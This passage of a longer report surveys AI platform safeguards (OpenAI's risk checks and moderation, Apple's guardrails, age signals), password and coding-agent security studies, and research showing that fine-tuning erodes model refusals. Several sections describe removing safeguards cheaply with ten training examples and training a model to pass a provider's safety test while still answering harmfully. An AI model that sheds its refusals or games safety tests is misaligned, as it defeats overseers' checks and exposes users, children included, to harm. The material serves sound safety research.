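The compulsory checks began with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests to that model by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. It may also delay answers to a suspicious user while it runs further checks. At present OpenAI may block individual users over risky biological or chemical activity, and it has a separate access programme for life scientists who have good reasons to ask. Checks of this kind wouldn't detect a toy bear insulting children.

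Because OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation, an honest developer could lose access over one user's requests. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and one of them keeps asking about nerve agents. They all share the app's account, so OpenAI can't easily tell whether the requests come from one person or many. The developer can solve this by labelling each request with a *safety identifier*, a scrambled code that stands for one user. OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the others.

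The API doesn't require developers to send identifiers, but a developer who doesn't may lose the entire service because of one customer. This risk is a stronger incentive than a recommendation, provided that the developer knows about it. A small company with a shipping deadline may first learn of it from the warning email. Blocking an identifier also achieves little if the banned user can open another account in the app, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to prevent this.

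For most other harms, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A developer can send text to it separately or request scores along with the model's answer. OpenAI explains that the model still answers as usual in the second case, so the scores protect users only if the developer writes code that reads them and decides whether to show the answer.

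Even a careful developer could miss some of the service's limits. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model produces it, but the moderation scores arrive only when the answer is complete. By then the user may have read all of it. The service doesn't check audio, so the toy maker has to send it a transcript of what the child said. Several categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer submits a picture by itself, the service returns a score of zero for those categories, which looks like a clean result but means that the service didn't check the picture for them.

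Unlike Google's cloud filter, OpenAI's moderation model changes over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading it and warns that developers who set their own cut-off scores may need to adjust them. If a developer leaves an old cut-off in place, the filter could become stricter or laxer than intended.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends that developers attack their own product before release, have people review outputs in high-stakes fields, make users log in, limit how much they can type and give them a way to report problems. Most of these steps require knowledge of the product, so OpenAI could hardly do them for developers. A platform could, however, require developers to make users log in. OpenAI only recommends this and accepts that it may not suit every use.

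On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another optional tool, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, along with practical guidance for developers. Many services already compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, but this method can't detect images that nobody has catalogued, including newly generated ones. The classifier aims to catch these.

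The tool is free, but developers have to apply for it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST's free program, Coop, does both, and OpenAI launched the classifier with a connection to it. Developers therefore need OpenAI's approval to switch this classifier on, whereas Microsoft requires approval to switch a filter off. OpenAI's requirement makes sense, because a company that detects this material without a plan for handling it creates new problems. It also means the classifier will mostly reach companies that are already organised enough to apply.

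OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to older tools of the same kind, such as fingerprint matching from Meta and YouTube and classifiers from Google and the nonprofit Thorn. OpenAI runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to its own products, reports what it finds and bans the accounts involved.

Anthropic's division of labour, described earlier, is similar. Anthropic monitors every customer, while its contract requires developers to provide safeguards for children. If a toy maker ignores this duty, its toy still works and the contract goes unenforced until somebody at Anthropic notices.

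### Apple's guardrails have a softer mode and no off switch

An app that uses the language model built into Apple's operating systems gets Apple's guardrails automatically. *Safety and Best Practices*, a chapter of an independent developer's guide to Apple's framework, describes two modes. The default mode returns an error if the system flags the prompt or the answer as unsafe. The permissive mode is for apps that mainly summarise or rephrase text the user has supplied.

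A diary app shows why permissive mode exists. Suppose a user writes about a death in the family and asks for a summary. In the default mode, the system may reject the entry because of its subject, even though the app is only summarizing the user's own words. In permissive mode, the sensitive input doesn't by itself cause an error, and the model attempts the summary, though it can still refuse because of its refusal training. Permissive mode applies only to plain text. If the app asks for structured data, such as a form with a field for the writer's mood, the default guardrails apply again.

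Apple's guardrails allow some adjustment, but no setting turns them off. Microsoft's filter works similarly for customers without approval. Apple can change how strict its guardrails are for every app at once. During testing in the summer of 2025, many developers felt that the guardrails blocked reasonable requests, and Apple had relaxed them somewhat by the time it released iOS 26.

One safety disadvantage of running the model on the device is that there is no central record of requests like the one OpenAI uses to warn and ban customers. The lock also covers only Apple's own model. If an app sends its questions to another company's API instead, that company's defaults apply.

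Apple leaves some protections for app developers to adopt. Its Sensitive Content Analysis framework checks images for nudity on the device, but only in apps whose developers have built it in. A messaging app for teenagers could omit the check even though the phone supports it.

### Settings are not usage

| Safeguard | Layer | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content | API | Medium in July 2024; off from Gemini 2.5 (October 2026) | The developer |
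| Gemini child-safety block | API | On (October 2026) | Only Google |
| Microsoft filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | Cloud service | On at medium severity (December 2025) | Any customer can move the threshold; switching off needs approval |
| Microsoft filter for instructions hidden in documents | Cloud service | Off (December 2025) | Any customer |
| Bedrock guardrails | Cloud service | None until the customer creates one (April 2026) | The customer, whose administrator can impose one on every team |
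| OpenAI risk checks | API | On since GPT-5 | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI moderation scores | API | Off | The developer |
| OpenAI child-abuse image classifier | API | Off (November 2026) | Developers whom OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic monitoring | API | On | Only Anthropic |
| Apple guardrails | Operating system | On since iOS 26 | The developer can choose permissive mode but can't switch them off |

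The locked entries mostly concern child abuse and weapons, where hardly any legitimate product needs an exception and a platform can recognise the harm without knowing much about the product. Insults, sexual content and violence usually come with a setting, because a novelist and a primary school want different limits. The main exceptions are Apple's guardrails and the minimum level of Microsoft's filter, which are general-purpose but locked.

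Documentation is decent evidence of what a platform intends, but it contains mistakes. Google says on its cloud page that the filters are off by default for current models, but labels the medium threshold "default" in one of the page's code samples. Microsoft's instructions for its older portal listed a low threshold for image generation in May 2026, and Microsoft listed a medium one in June. That could be a real change, a difference between portals or an error. Anyone with an account can settle such questions by sending a prompt that should trigger the filter, which Microsoft suggests doing to confirm that its defaults are active.

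Platforms can tell from their logs how many customers have kept the default, which a test prompt can't show. The most useful number would be the share of Gemini requests that went through an adjustable filter before and after the default changed. If Google's customers behaved like the average participant in the studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, that share would have fallen by about 27 percentage points. The fall was probably larger, because many programmers have never seen the setting. These estimates are guesses based on research on pensions and organ donation.

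Even a count would leave the effect on harm unknown. Google changed Gemini's default filter setting and the model together, so comparing outcomes before and after the change can't isolate the filter's effect. If Gemini 2.5 caused fewer incidents than Gemini 1.5, better refusal training could have outweighed the loss of the filter, or the filter might never have mattered. Separating the effects of the filter and the model would require running the new model with the old filter for some customers and without it for others. Only Google could do this across all of Gemini's traffic, although a large customer could try it within a single product.

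### Age signals from January 2027

Knowing that the child who asked about matches is five would have helped most with the question, but every platform so far lacks that information. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), adopted in 2025, will soon require operating systems to collect users' ages. It was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 when Alajaji (2026) wrote about it on 24 November in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*. Alajaji works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the law.

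The law requires the supplier of an operating system to ask for the user's age or birth date when the account holder sets up the device. When an app's developer requests it, the operating system must report whether the user is under 13, from 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the supplier may send only the minimum information needed to comply, so the app receives the age bracket but not the birth date.

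Developers must also request the signal when somebody downloads and launches their app, and treat it as the primary indicator of the user's age, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye. This arrangement resembles the compulsory choice discussed earlier, except that the state requires the question, a parent answers it once, and every app on the device gets the same answer.

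The age may be wrong because, as Kelley Drye notes, the operating system doesn't have to verify it and relies entirely on what the account holder enters. A parent in a hurry can type anything, and a ten-year-old who is given an old tablet may still be listed as an adult. But even an unverified age is much better for a careless developer than no information, since most parents who set up a device for a small child have no particular reason to lie.

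The signal tells the app's developer that the user is under 13, but it protects the child only if someone acts on it, such as by adding instructions to the prompt, choosing a stricter filter or refusing to open the chatbot. If the developer does nothing, the model gives a seven-year-old the same answer it would have given an adult. A platform could close this gap by accepting the age bracket with each request and tightening its own filter to match. The developer would then only have to pass along the age bracket supplied by the operating system.

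The law probably doesn't help with the talking bear. It covers computers, mobile devices and other general-purpose machines, and a toy that only talks is hard to classify as one. Many smart toys connect to an app on a parent's phone, but the signal describes the phone's primary user, so the app would correctly report an adult even while the bear was talking to a child.

The details may still change under AB 1856, a bill to amend the law, which passed its last vote in the legislature by 69 to 0 on 27 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026). The bill would apply the duty only to operating systems with an account-setup feature, and would exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, change and redistribute it. Most versions of Linux have such a licence. The exemption makes some sense, because a user who can alter the operating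 system can also remove the age question, much as someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals.

The bill would also forbid anyone to request the signal unless this or another law requires it, presumably to stop companies from collecting ages for advertising. But a chatbot used through a web browser isn't an app from an app store, so its developer may have no duty to request the signal. A developer without that duty who wanted to protect children voluntarily would have to find out users' ages some other way.

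## Experiments with programmers who must choose security themselves

Researchers at the University of Bonn in Germany have tested what programmers do when a safeguard is available but switched off, which a platform's documentation can't show. They used password storage, which, unlike content safety, has a known right answer.

If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals its database can read them all. A careful programmer instead stores a *hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. Before hashing, the program should add a *salt*, a random value that differs for each user. Without salts, users with the same password have the same hash, and a thief can match stolen hashes to common passwords using a table prepared in advance.

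### Students with an opt-in safeguard

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 20 computer science students had up to eight hours to write the registration function of a social network. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. The researchers told a randomly chosen half to store passwords securely, and told the others only that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use.

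Half of each group worked with Spring, a Java framework (a collection of ready-made code) that includes secure password hashing for programmers who choose to call it. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where they had to implement hashing and salting themselves.

Of the 20 students who were asked for security, 12 at least hashed the passwords, while none of the other 20 did. That gap is much too large to be luck, though the zero may be partly luck. If one student in ten would normally hash the passwords, a group of 20 would include no such student about 12% of the time.

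Ten of the students who got no security instruction had Spring, and none used the good opt-in safeguard it offers, so without a reminder the safeguard did no better than having none. This result is consistent with the earlier worked example's assumption that an opt-in filter covers 2% of the harm from careless developers, though a sample of ten is too small to distinguish 2% from 10%. The experiment can't show how much a default-on safeguard would have helped, because it didn't include a framework that hashes passwords unless the programmer stops it.

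Among the students who were told, 7 of 10 succeeded with Spring and 5 of 10 with JSF, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All seven who succeeded with Spring scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' security scale, roughly the industry standard, while scores with JSF ranged from 2 to 6. The difference in scores wasn't statistically significant either after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, but it is what one would expect if Spring's function handles most of the security choices automatically.

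Eight of the 20 students without the instruction said they didn't know that hashing and salting mattered. Others put working code first, or said that security wasn't part of the task. Of the 14 students who were given the instruction and believed they had succeeded, nine said they would have done the same without it. That seems very optimistic, since only two of the 20 students without the instruction tried.

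### Freelancers and company developers

Many students also said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They paid 43 freelancers €100 or €200 each to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site in JSF. Excluding one freelancer who suspected it was a study, 13 of the 21 who were told to store passwords securely did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't told.

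The higher fee had no statistically significant effect on security, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the version of the job that asked for security, compared with 12 of 18 for the version that didn't mention it. The researchers assigned the versions at random, but freelancers chose whether to accept, so those who accepted the version asking for security may have been more comfortable with security than those who accepted the other. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable than the one with students.

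The researchers counted any hash as secure, which is generous. Five of the 13 successful freelancers used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and only five reached 6 points. Other freelancers used Base64, which rewrites text in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it without a key. One argued that the clear-text password was no longer visible.

If a freelancer's code stored passwords in plain text, the "start-up" then asked for secure storage. Adding it took a median of about three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more. Most of these freelancers did not object to the safeguard and could add something quickly, so they resemble the careless developer much more than the determined one.

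Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, hired freelancers for a similar task but told them it was research. Fifteen of the 22 freelancers who were told to store passwords securely submitted secure solutions, compared with 5 of the 21 who weren't. The similar result suggests that knowing they are in a study doesn't change freelancers' behaviour much, at least for this task.

Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, reports that 36 professionals employed by companies submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either students or freelancers. The instruction and the framework still had significant effects on the professionals. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, conclude that students are acceptable stand-ins for testing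 whether a change improves security, rather than for measuring how secure the result is. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of a default's effect than for the exact values of *a* in the formula.

A second programmer doesn't reliably catch insecure password code. When Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelancers to review such code, almost half wanted to release it.

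### Automatic, compulsory and optional salts

The 2019 freelancer study also contains a small comparison that comes closer to testing defaults. Of the 43 freelancers, 29 eventually used a hash function. Among these functions, bcrypt adds a random salt automatically, PBKDF2 requires the programmer to supply one, and the rest, such as MD5 and SHA-256, use no salt unless the programmer adds one.

| Hash function | How it treats the salt | Freelancers who used it | Added any salt | Added a random salt |
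|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt | Automatic | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PBKDF2 | Compulsory | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| MD5, SHA-256 and others | Optional | 17 | 3 | 1 |

The compulsory version worked nearly as well as the automatic one, but one of the five freelancers met the requirement by writing a fixed salt into the program, which gives every user the same one. If a provider made developers answer a question about children before activating an account, some might answer just as carelessly.

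Freelancers chose their own hash functions, and those who picked bcrypt may have known more, so the table probably overstates the effect of the automatic salt. But knowledge can't explain all of the effect. In a later experiment, one student who had never heard of salting copied a bcrypt example from ChatGPT and properly salted the passwords as a result.

### Simpler libraries and warnings

In 2017, Acar and colleagues gave each of 256 Python programmers recruited through GitHub one of five cryptographic libraries and asked them to complete security tasks with it. According to the summary by Naiakshina and colleagues, simpler libraries helped programmers write secure code, but the libraries also needed documentation with plenty of examples. With most of the libraries, fewer than 80% of the solutions were secure. In a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer wrongly believed the code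 was secure, so asking developers whether their code is secure isn't a good substitute for checking it.

These programmers knew that their task involved security, so the study measured whether people who try to use a safeguard use it correctly. The Bonn studies mainly measured whether people think to use one.

A warning might also reach programmers who never think of the safeguard. Gorski and colleagues (2018) built security warnings and advice into a cryptographic library and tested them with 53 GitHub users. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of the participants who received a warning improved their insecure code. An AI provider could easily do the same by returning a warning whenever an application sends requests without having chosen a filter setting. Developers would still be free to choose, which matters to the medical service that needs the filter off. But 73% is a rough figure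 because the 53 participants were split between groups, and programmers who see a warning every day may learn to ignore it.

### Programmers with AI assistants

These studies took place before programmers could ask a chatbot to write their code. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They randomly divided the freelancers into four groups of 20. They told one group to use an AI tool, another to store passwords securely, and a third to do both, and gave the fourth neither instruction.

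Of the 20 freelancers given no extra instruction, 15 first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. So did 17 of the 20 told to use AI. The number was 3 among those told to store passwords securely and 6 among those given both instructions.

The contrast is even sharper among people who used an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. In the group told only to use AI, 12 of 15 users submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. In the group also told about security, none of the 13 users did, though four used weak, unsalted hashes. The tools could evidently produce hashing code, but whether it ended up in the submitted code depended largely on whether anyone had asked for it.

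Yardim and colleagues also found that, among freelancers given both instructions, those who used AI scored significantly higher than those who didn't. This evidence is weaker because the freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and someone who ignored it may well have ignored the one about passwords too.

Screen recordings show how two of the students ended up not using bcrypt. ChatGPT recommended it to one student in the middle of an answer about something else, and the student adopted everything except the hashing. The other had been told to store passwords securely and tried to use bcrypt but couldn't install it, so the student asked ChatGPT for a method that needed no extra library and got SHA-256 without a salt. Password hashing built into the framework would have avoided the installation problem.

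### Coding agents and the security reminder

Many people now practice vibe coding, in which they describe a program to an AI agent and read little of the code it writes. If nobody mentions security, the program's security depends on what the agent does by default.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The 392 tasks combined 28 kinds of application with 14 frameworks. The researchers tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. About half of the working programs were exploitable. Even the best model produced a working program that withstood the attacks in only 35% of the tasks. The real share of secure programs could be lower, because those that survived may have flaws the experts didn't try to exploit.

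Those models are old now, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) used a different set of tasks and found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) includes a direct equivalent of the Bonn experiment, testing four models on 450 tasks with and without one extra sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the models, the sentence raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 15 to 21 percentage points, with almost no change in how many worked. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, didn't improve as much. Even with the extra sentence, the programs for most tasks were insecure.

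Agents repeat part of the human pattern. They write safer code when asked, and the small drop in working programs suggests that they could have done so without being asked. The reminder seems to help them less than it helped the freelancers in 2019, whose success rate rose by 43 points, but the two numbers aren't really comparable. The freelancers' instruction specifically mentioned the password, and any hash counted as success. The agents had to work out which dangers applied, and their code then had to withstand an attack.

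The reminder helped least with flaws that depend on knowledge of the particular application. Three of the models reached about 50% on tasks involving file paths and memory errors, but did badly on tasks where the program had to withhold private data or refuse to fetch forbidden addresses. Someone has to decide which data are private, and although an agent can often guess, the instruction to "be secure" doesn't specify which they are.

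*Last Secure Code Benchmark* attributes the remaining failures to a lack of security knowledge, but that is probably only part of the explanation. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined records of agents at work and found that they often recognised a risk but failed to fix it, much like the student who skipped the hashing. Asking for "production-ready" code reduced one category of problem, hidden security rules, from 24.2% to 6.1%, but increased another, insecure instructions, from 8.3% to 25.0%.

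That prompt was still one of the two most effective measures in the study. The other was a hardened *harness* (the software around a model that gives it tools and controls how it works). A company that sells a coding agent can supply such a harness to all its customers.

Training can also make the model itself write more secure code. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents which wrote insecure code were less likely to plan and test for security requirements that the user hadn't stated. In the same study, a model trained to do both completed more tasks securely, including tasks with kinds of flaw that were missing from its training, and its general coding ability didn't suffer. This is about as close as the coding experiments come to a safeguard that is on by default. It avoids the main weakness of a reminder, which is that somebody has to remember to write it.

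### From passwords to content filters

None of these experiments asked programmers to choose a content filter for an AI product. Many of the password failures came from a lack of awareness, which should also affect the choice of filters. It may be worse there, since a programmer is more likely to have heard of hashing than of Gemini's harassment threshold. The benefit of a default carries over less easily. A framework could hash all passwords automatically because hardly any legitimate website needs them in plain text, but more developers would have good reasons to switch off a content filter.

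A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could hire freelancers to build a chatbot for a toy and randomly give each of them an API whose filter is off, on, or inactive until they answer a question about the users' ages. They could then send every finished chatbot the same children's questions and count the harmful answers. This would measure the effect on the chatbots' answers as well as on the filter setting the freelancers chose.

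If the filter were active in 20% of the products under one default and 60% under another, a little over 20 freelancers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90%, which might be the gap between a default-on filter and a compulsory question, would take about 200 per group. Even the larger experiment would mostly involve careless developers, because a freelancer hired to build a toy has no reason to want the filter off.

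## Laboratory tests of safeguards after fine-tuning

A toy maker that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand bedtime conversations may weaken the model's refusals even if it changes no safety settings. Researchers measure this effect by sending the model the same harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. The researchers used the officially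 recommended settings for Llama-2, so a developer who carefully followed the instructions could have got the same result.

After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a developer who tested the fine-tuned model only with violent prompts might have missed most of the loss of safeguards.

Removing safeguards deliberately is cheaper and more thorough than weakening them by accident. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate to 88.8% with ten training examples chosen for the purpose, which cost under 20 cents. Fine-tuning therefore tends to make a model refuse less often when the developer is careless, and hardly ever when the developer is determined to remove its safeguards. Experiments like these can show whether a safeguard survives further training, but not how many developers remove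 it or what anyone does with the resulting model.

Both of those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a repeat of the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each response received a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model gave a harmful answer and how specific and useful that answer was. After one pass through Dolly, the average scores were 0.30 for Llama and 0.20 and 0.22 for the Qwen models, all substantially higher than before.

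Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, made them substantially less safe, though harmful data caused a larger loss.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven ordinary tasks at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. Raising the rate tenfold made the loss of safety much larger in all three models on most tasks. It also usually improved task performance, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best will tend to keep the less safe one.

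How safe a model was before fine-tuning also mattered. Mistral initially gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen. It got considerably worse after fine-tuning, even at the lower rate.

An earlier study concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by training on a specific task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the study relied on cautious learning rates and models with stronger refusals. If they are right, the two results are compatible, and the risk depends on choices developers make for reasons unrelated to safety.

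The models in these newer experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most came out in 2024 or shortly before. The size of the effect in the largest open-weight models of late 2026 is therefore uncertain.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

The damage seems to affect how the model responds to a harmful request more than its ability to recognise one. *DataShield* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the model's tendency to comply had grown. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads from a harmful prompt to a refusal. It also cites cases in which harmful compliance levelled off at a high rate after as few as 100 training examples, far fewer than the toy maker's bedtime conversations.

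*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a model's refusals are more likely to survive fine-tuning when its original safety training data was less similar to the fine-tuning data. Downstream developers can rarely use this finding because model developers seldom publish their safety data.

Few developers would spot the change by using the product. The toy maker would check that the bear tells nice stories, which it now does better than before. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers don't know they are deploying a less safe model. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results, so even a developer who tests the model might get a misleading result.

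A single test of a model's safeguards after fine-tuning can be misleading. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, a model that accepts speech, on harmless recordings of different accents. The share of harmful prompts it complied with rose from 4.6% to 42.7% on one set of prompts and fell from 14.2% to 12.1% on another. A developer who used only the second set would have concluded that the model had become slightly safer. The researchers had filtered the recordings in a way that tends to pick out the riskiest ones, so these figures are probably worse than a typical developer's.

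A model that has become less capable can also look safer if someone measures only harm. When Qi and colleagues trained models for more passes through the Alpaca dataset, harmful answers did not keep increasing, and the researchers suspected that the extra training had made the models worse at answering anything. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that safety measurements should take capability into account.

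Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones people publish, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested variants from Hugging Face. Eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower than that model on a 100-point safety scale. One of the eight is the raw model from which Meta made the instruct version, so it had no refusal training to lose. The other seven scored on average 3.1 points lower, ranging from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop.

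These losses are small next to the ones Qi and colleagues found, which is mildly reassuring. But Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some deliberately unsafe ones, so their average isn't representative of ordinary developers' models. The scale may also be rather insensitive for such small models, since a variant whose maker deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, less than one trained to write code.

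### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 didn't lower it further. The rate was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of safety examples matters a great deal. Random samples from public safety datasets helped in some model and task combinations and made others worse. Their method picks the examples where the model's own answer is furthest from a proper refusal, which avoids training on requests the model already declines. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to an average of 13.7% of harmful prompts after this selection and 59.2% after random selection.

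Other repairs change the model's parameters. SafeLoRA, described in the paper on capability, compares the safety-trained version of a model with the raw one to estimate which parameter changes encode the safety training, then corrects fine-tuning updates that differ too much from those changes. Han and Takahashi's patch is a small correction, calculated once from the original model, that can be added to any model derived from it. The patch raised safety scores in the Llama group by about 8.5 points with little effect on general ability or needless refusals. It also raised scores in the Qwen group, but with a sharper trade-off.

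All of these are opt-in, so careless developers won't use them. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could mix in safety data by default. This looks promising because many developers use the same few libraries and hardly any have a reason to object. Judging by the laboratory results, the default examples would probably need to be chosen carefully for each model.

### Training on the provider's computers

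When a provider hosts the fine-tuning, the developer uploads examples and gets access to a customised model without receiving its parameters. The provider can therefore screen the examples, add its own safety data, test the finished model before making it available, filter its answers and close the developer's account.

Screening fine-tuning data works best when the data is openly harmful, and even then the results depend on the screener. Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful instructions through OpenAI's then-current moderation service, which flagged 17. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. But as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless data passes any such check because it contains nothing to flag. Screening therefore does little to prevent developers from weakening a model's safeguards by accident. It also requires the provider to read its customers'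 data, which some customers will dislike.

Testing the finished model protects better against accidents. If the toy maker's bedtime model explains how to make a bomb, the provider can discover this before any child uses it, then add safety data or refuse to activate the model. The toy maker doesn't have to know that the test exists. A determined customer can still train a model to pass the test. One model that Qi and colleagues built to do this gave worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of their test prompts, but to 63.3% under conditions that an ordinary test would not include.

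Stanford HAI argues in a policy brief that hosted fine-tuning moves the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That is true of refusals, which customers can now weaken. But the provider still has some control, because an output filter runs separately from the fine-tuned model and the customer can't train it away. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has no such filter unless they add one.

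### Leaving knowledge out of the model

For downloaded weights, researchers have looked for safeguards that further training can't easily undo. The most promising so far is filtering unwanted subjects out of the training data. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can get the model to use it again, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject from scratch.

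O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms common in papers related to biological threats and flagged documents containing at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

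The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On the stricter form of the test, which doesn't show the model a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, so this safeguard protects against careless developers too.

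In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps isn't much. The attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to start such training could continue for longer. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The test questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. This obstacle would stop many individuals, but probably not a government laboratory.

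O'Brien and colleagues tested how much filtering helps when the prompt supplies the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. The researchers note that someone who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the extra help may be limited. This argument is weaker for a novice who couldn't understand the paper alone.

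A provider could use this weakness to control access to sensitive information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. An approved vaccine researcher would get the information, but nobody could extract it from the model by jailbreaking, because the model never contained it.

Filtering training data is also much less effective against insults or willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, and that rudeness and compliance don't depend on such facts. Filtering would be a poor safeguard for the talking bear. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of the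 image generator Stable Diffusion 1.0 as weakly curated and its content filter as trivial to disable.

### Making a model forget, or resist retraining

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired, so developers can avoid the expense of training a new one. But Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

Tamper-resistant training simulates tampering while the safeguard is being trained, so that the model learns to withstand it. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing TAR, the best-known version, because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier researchers had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

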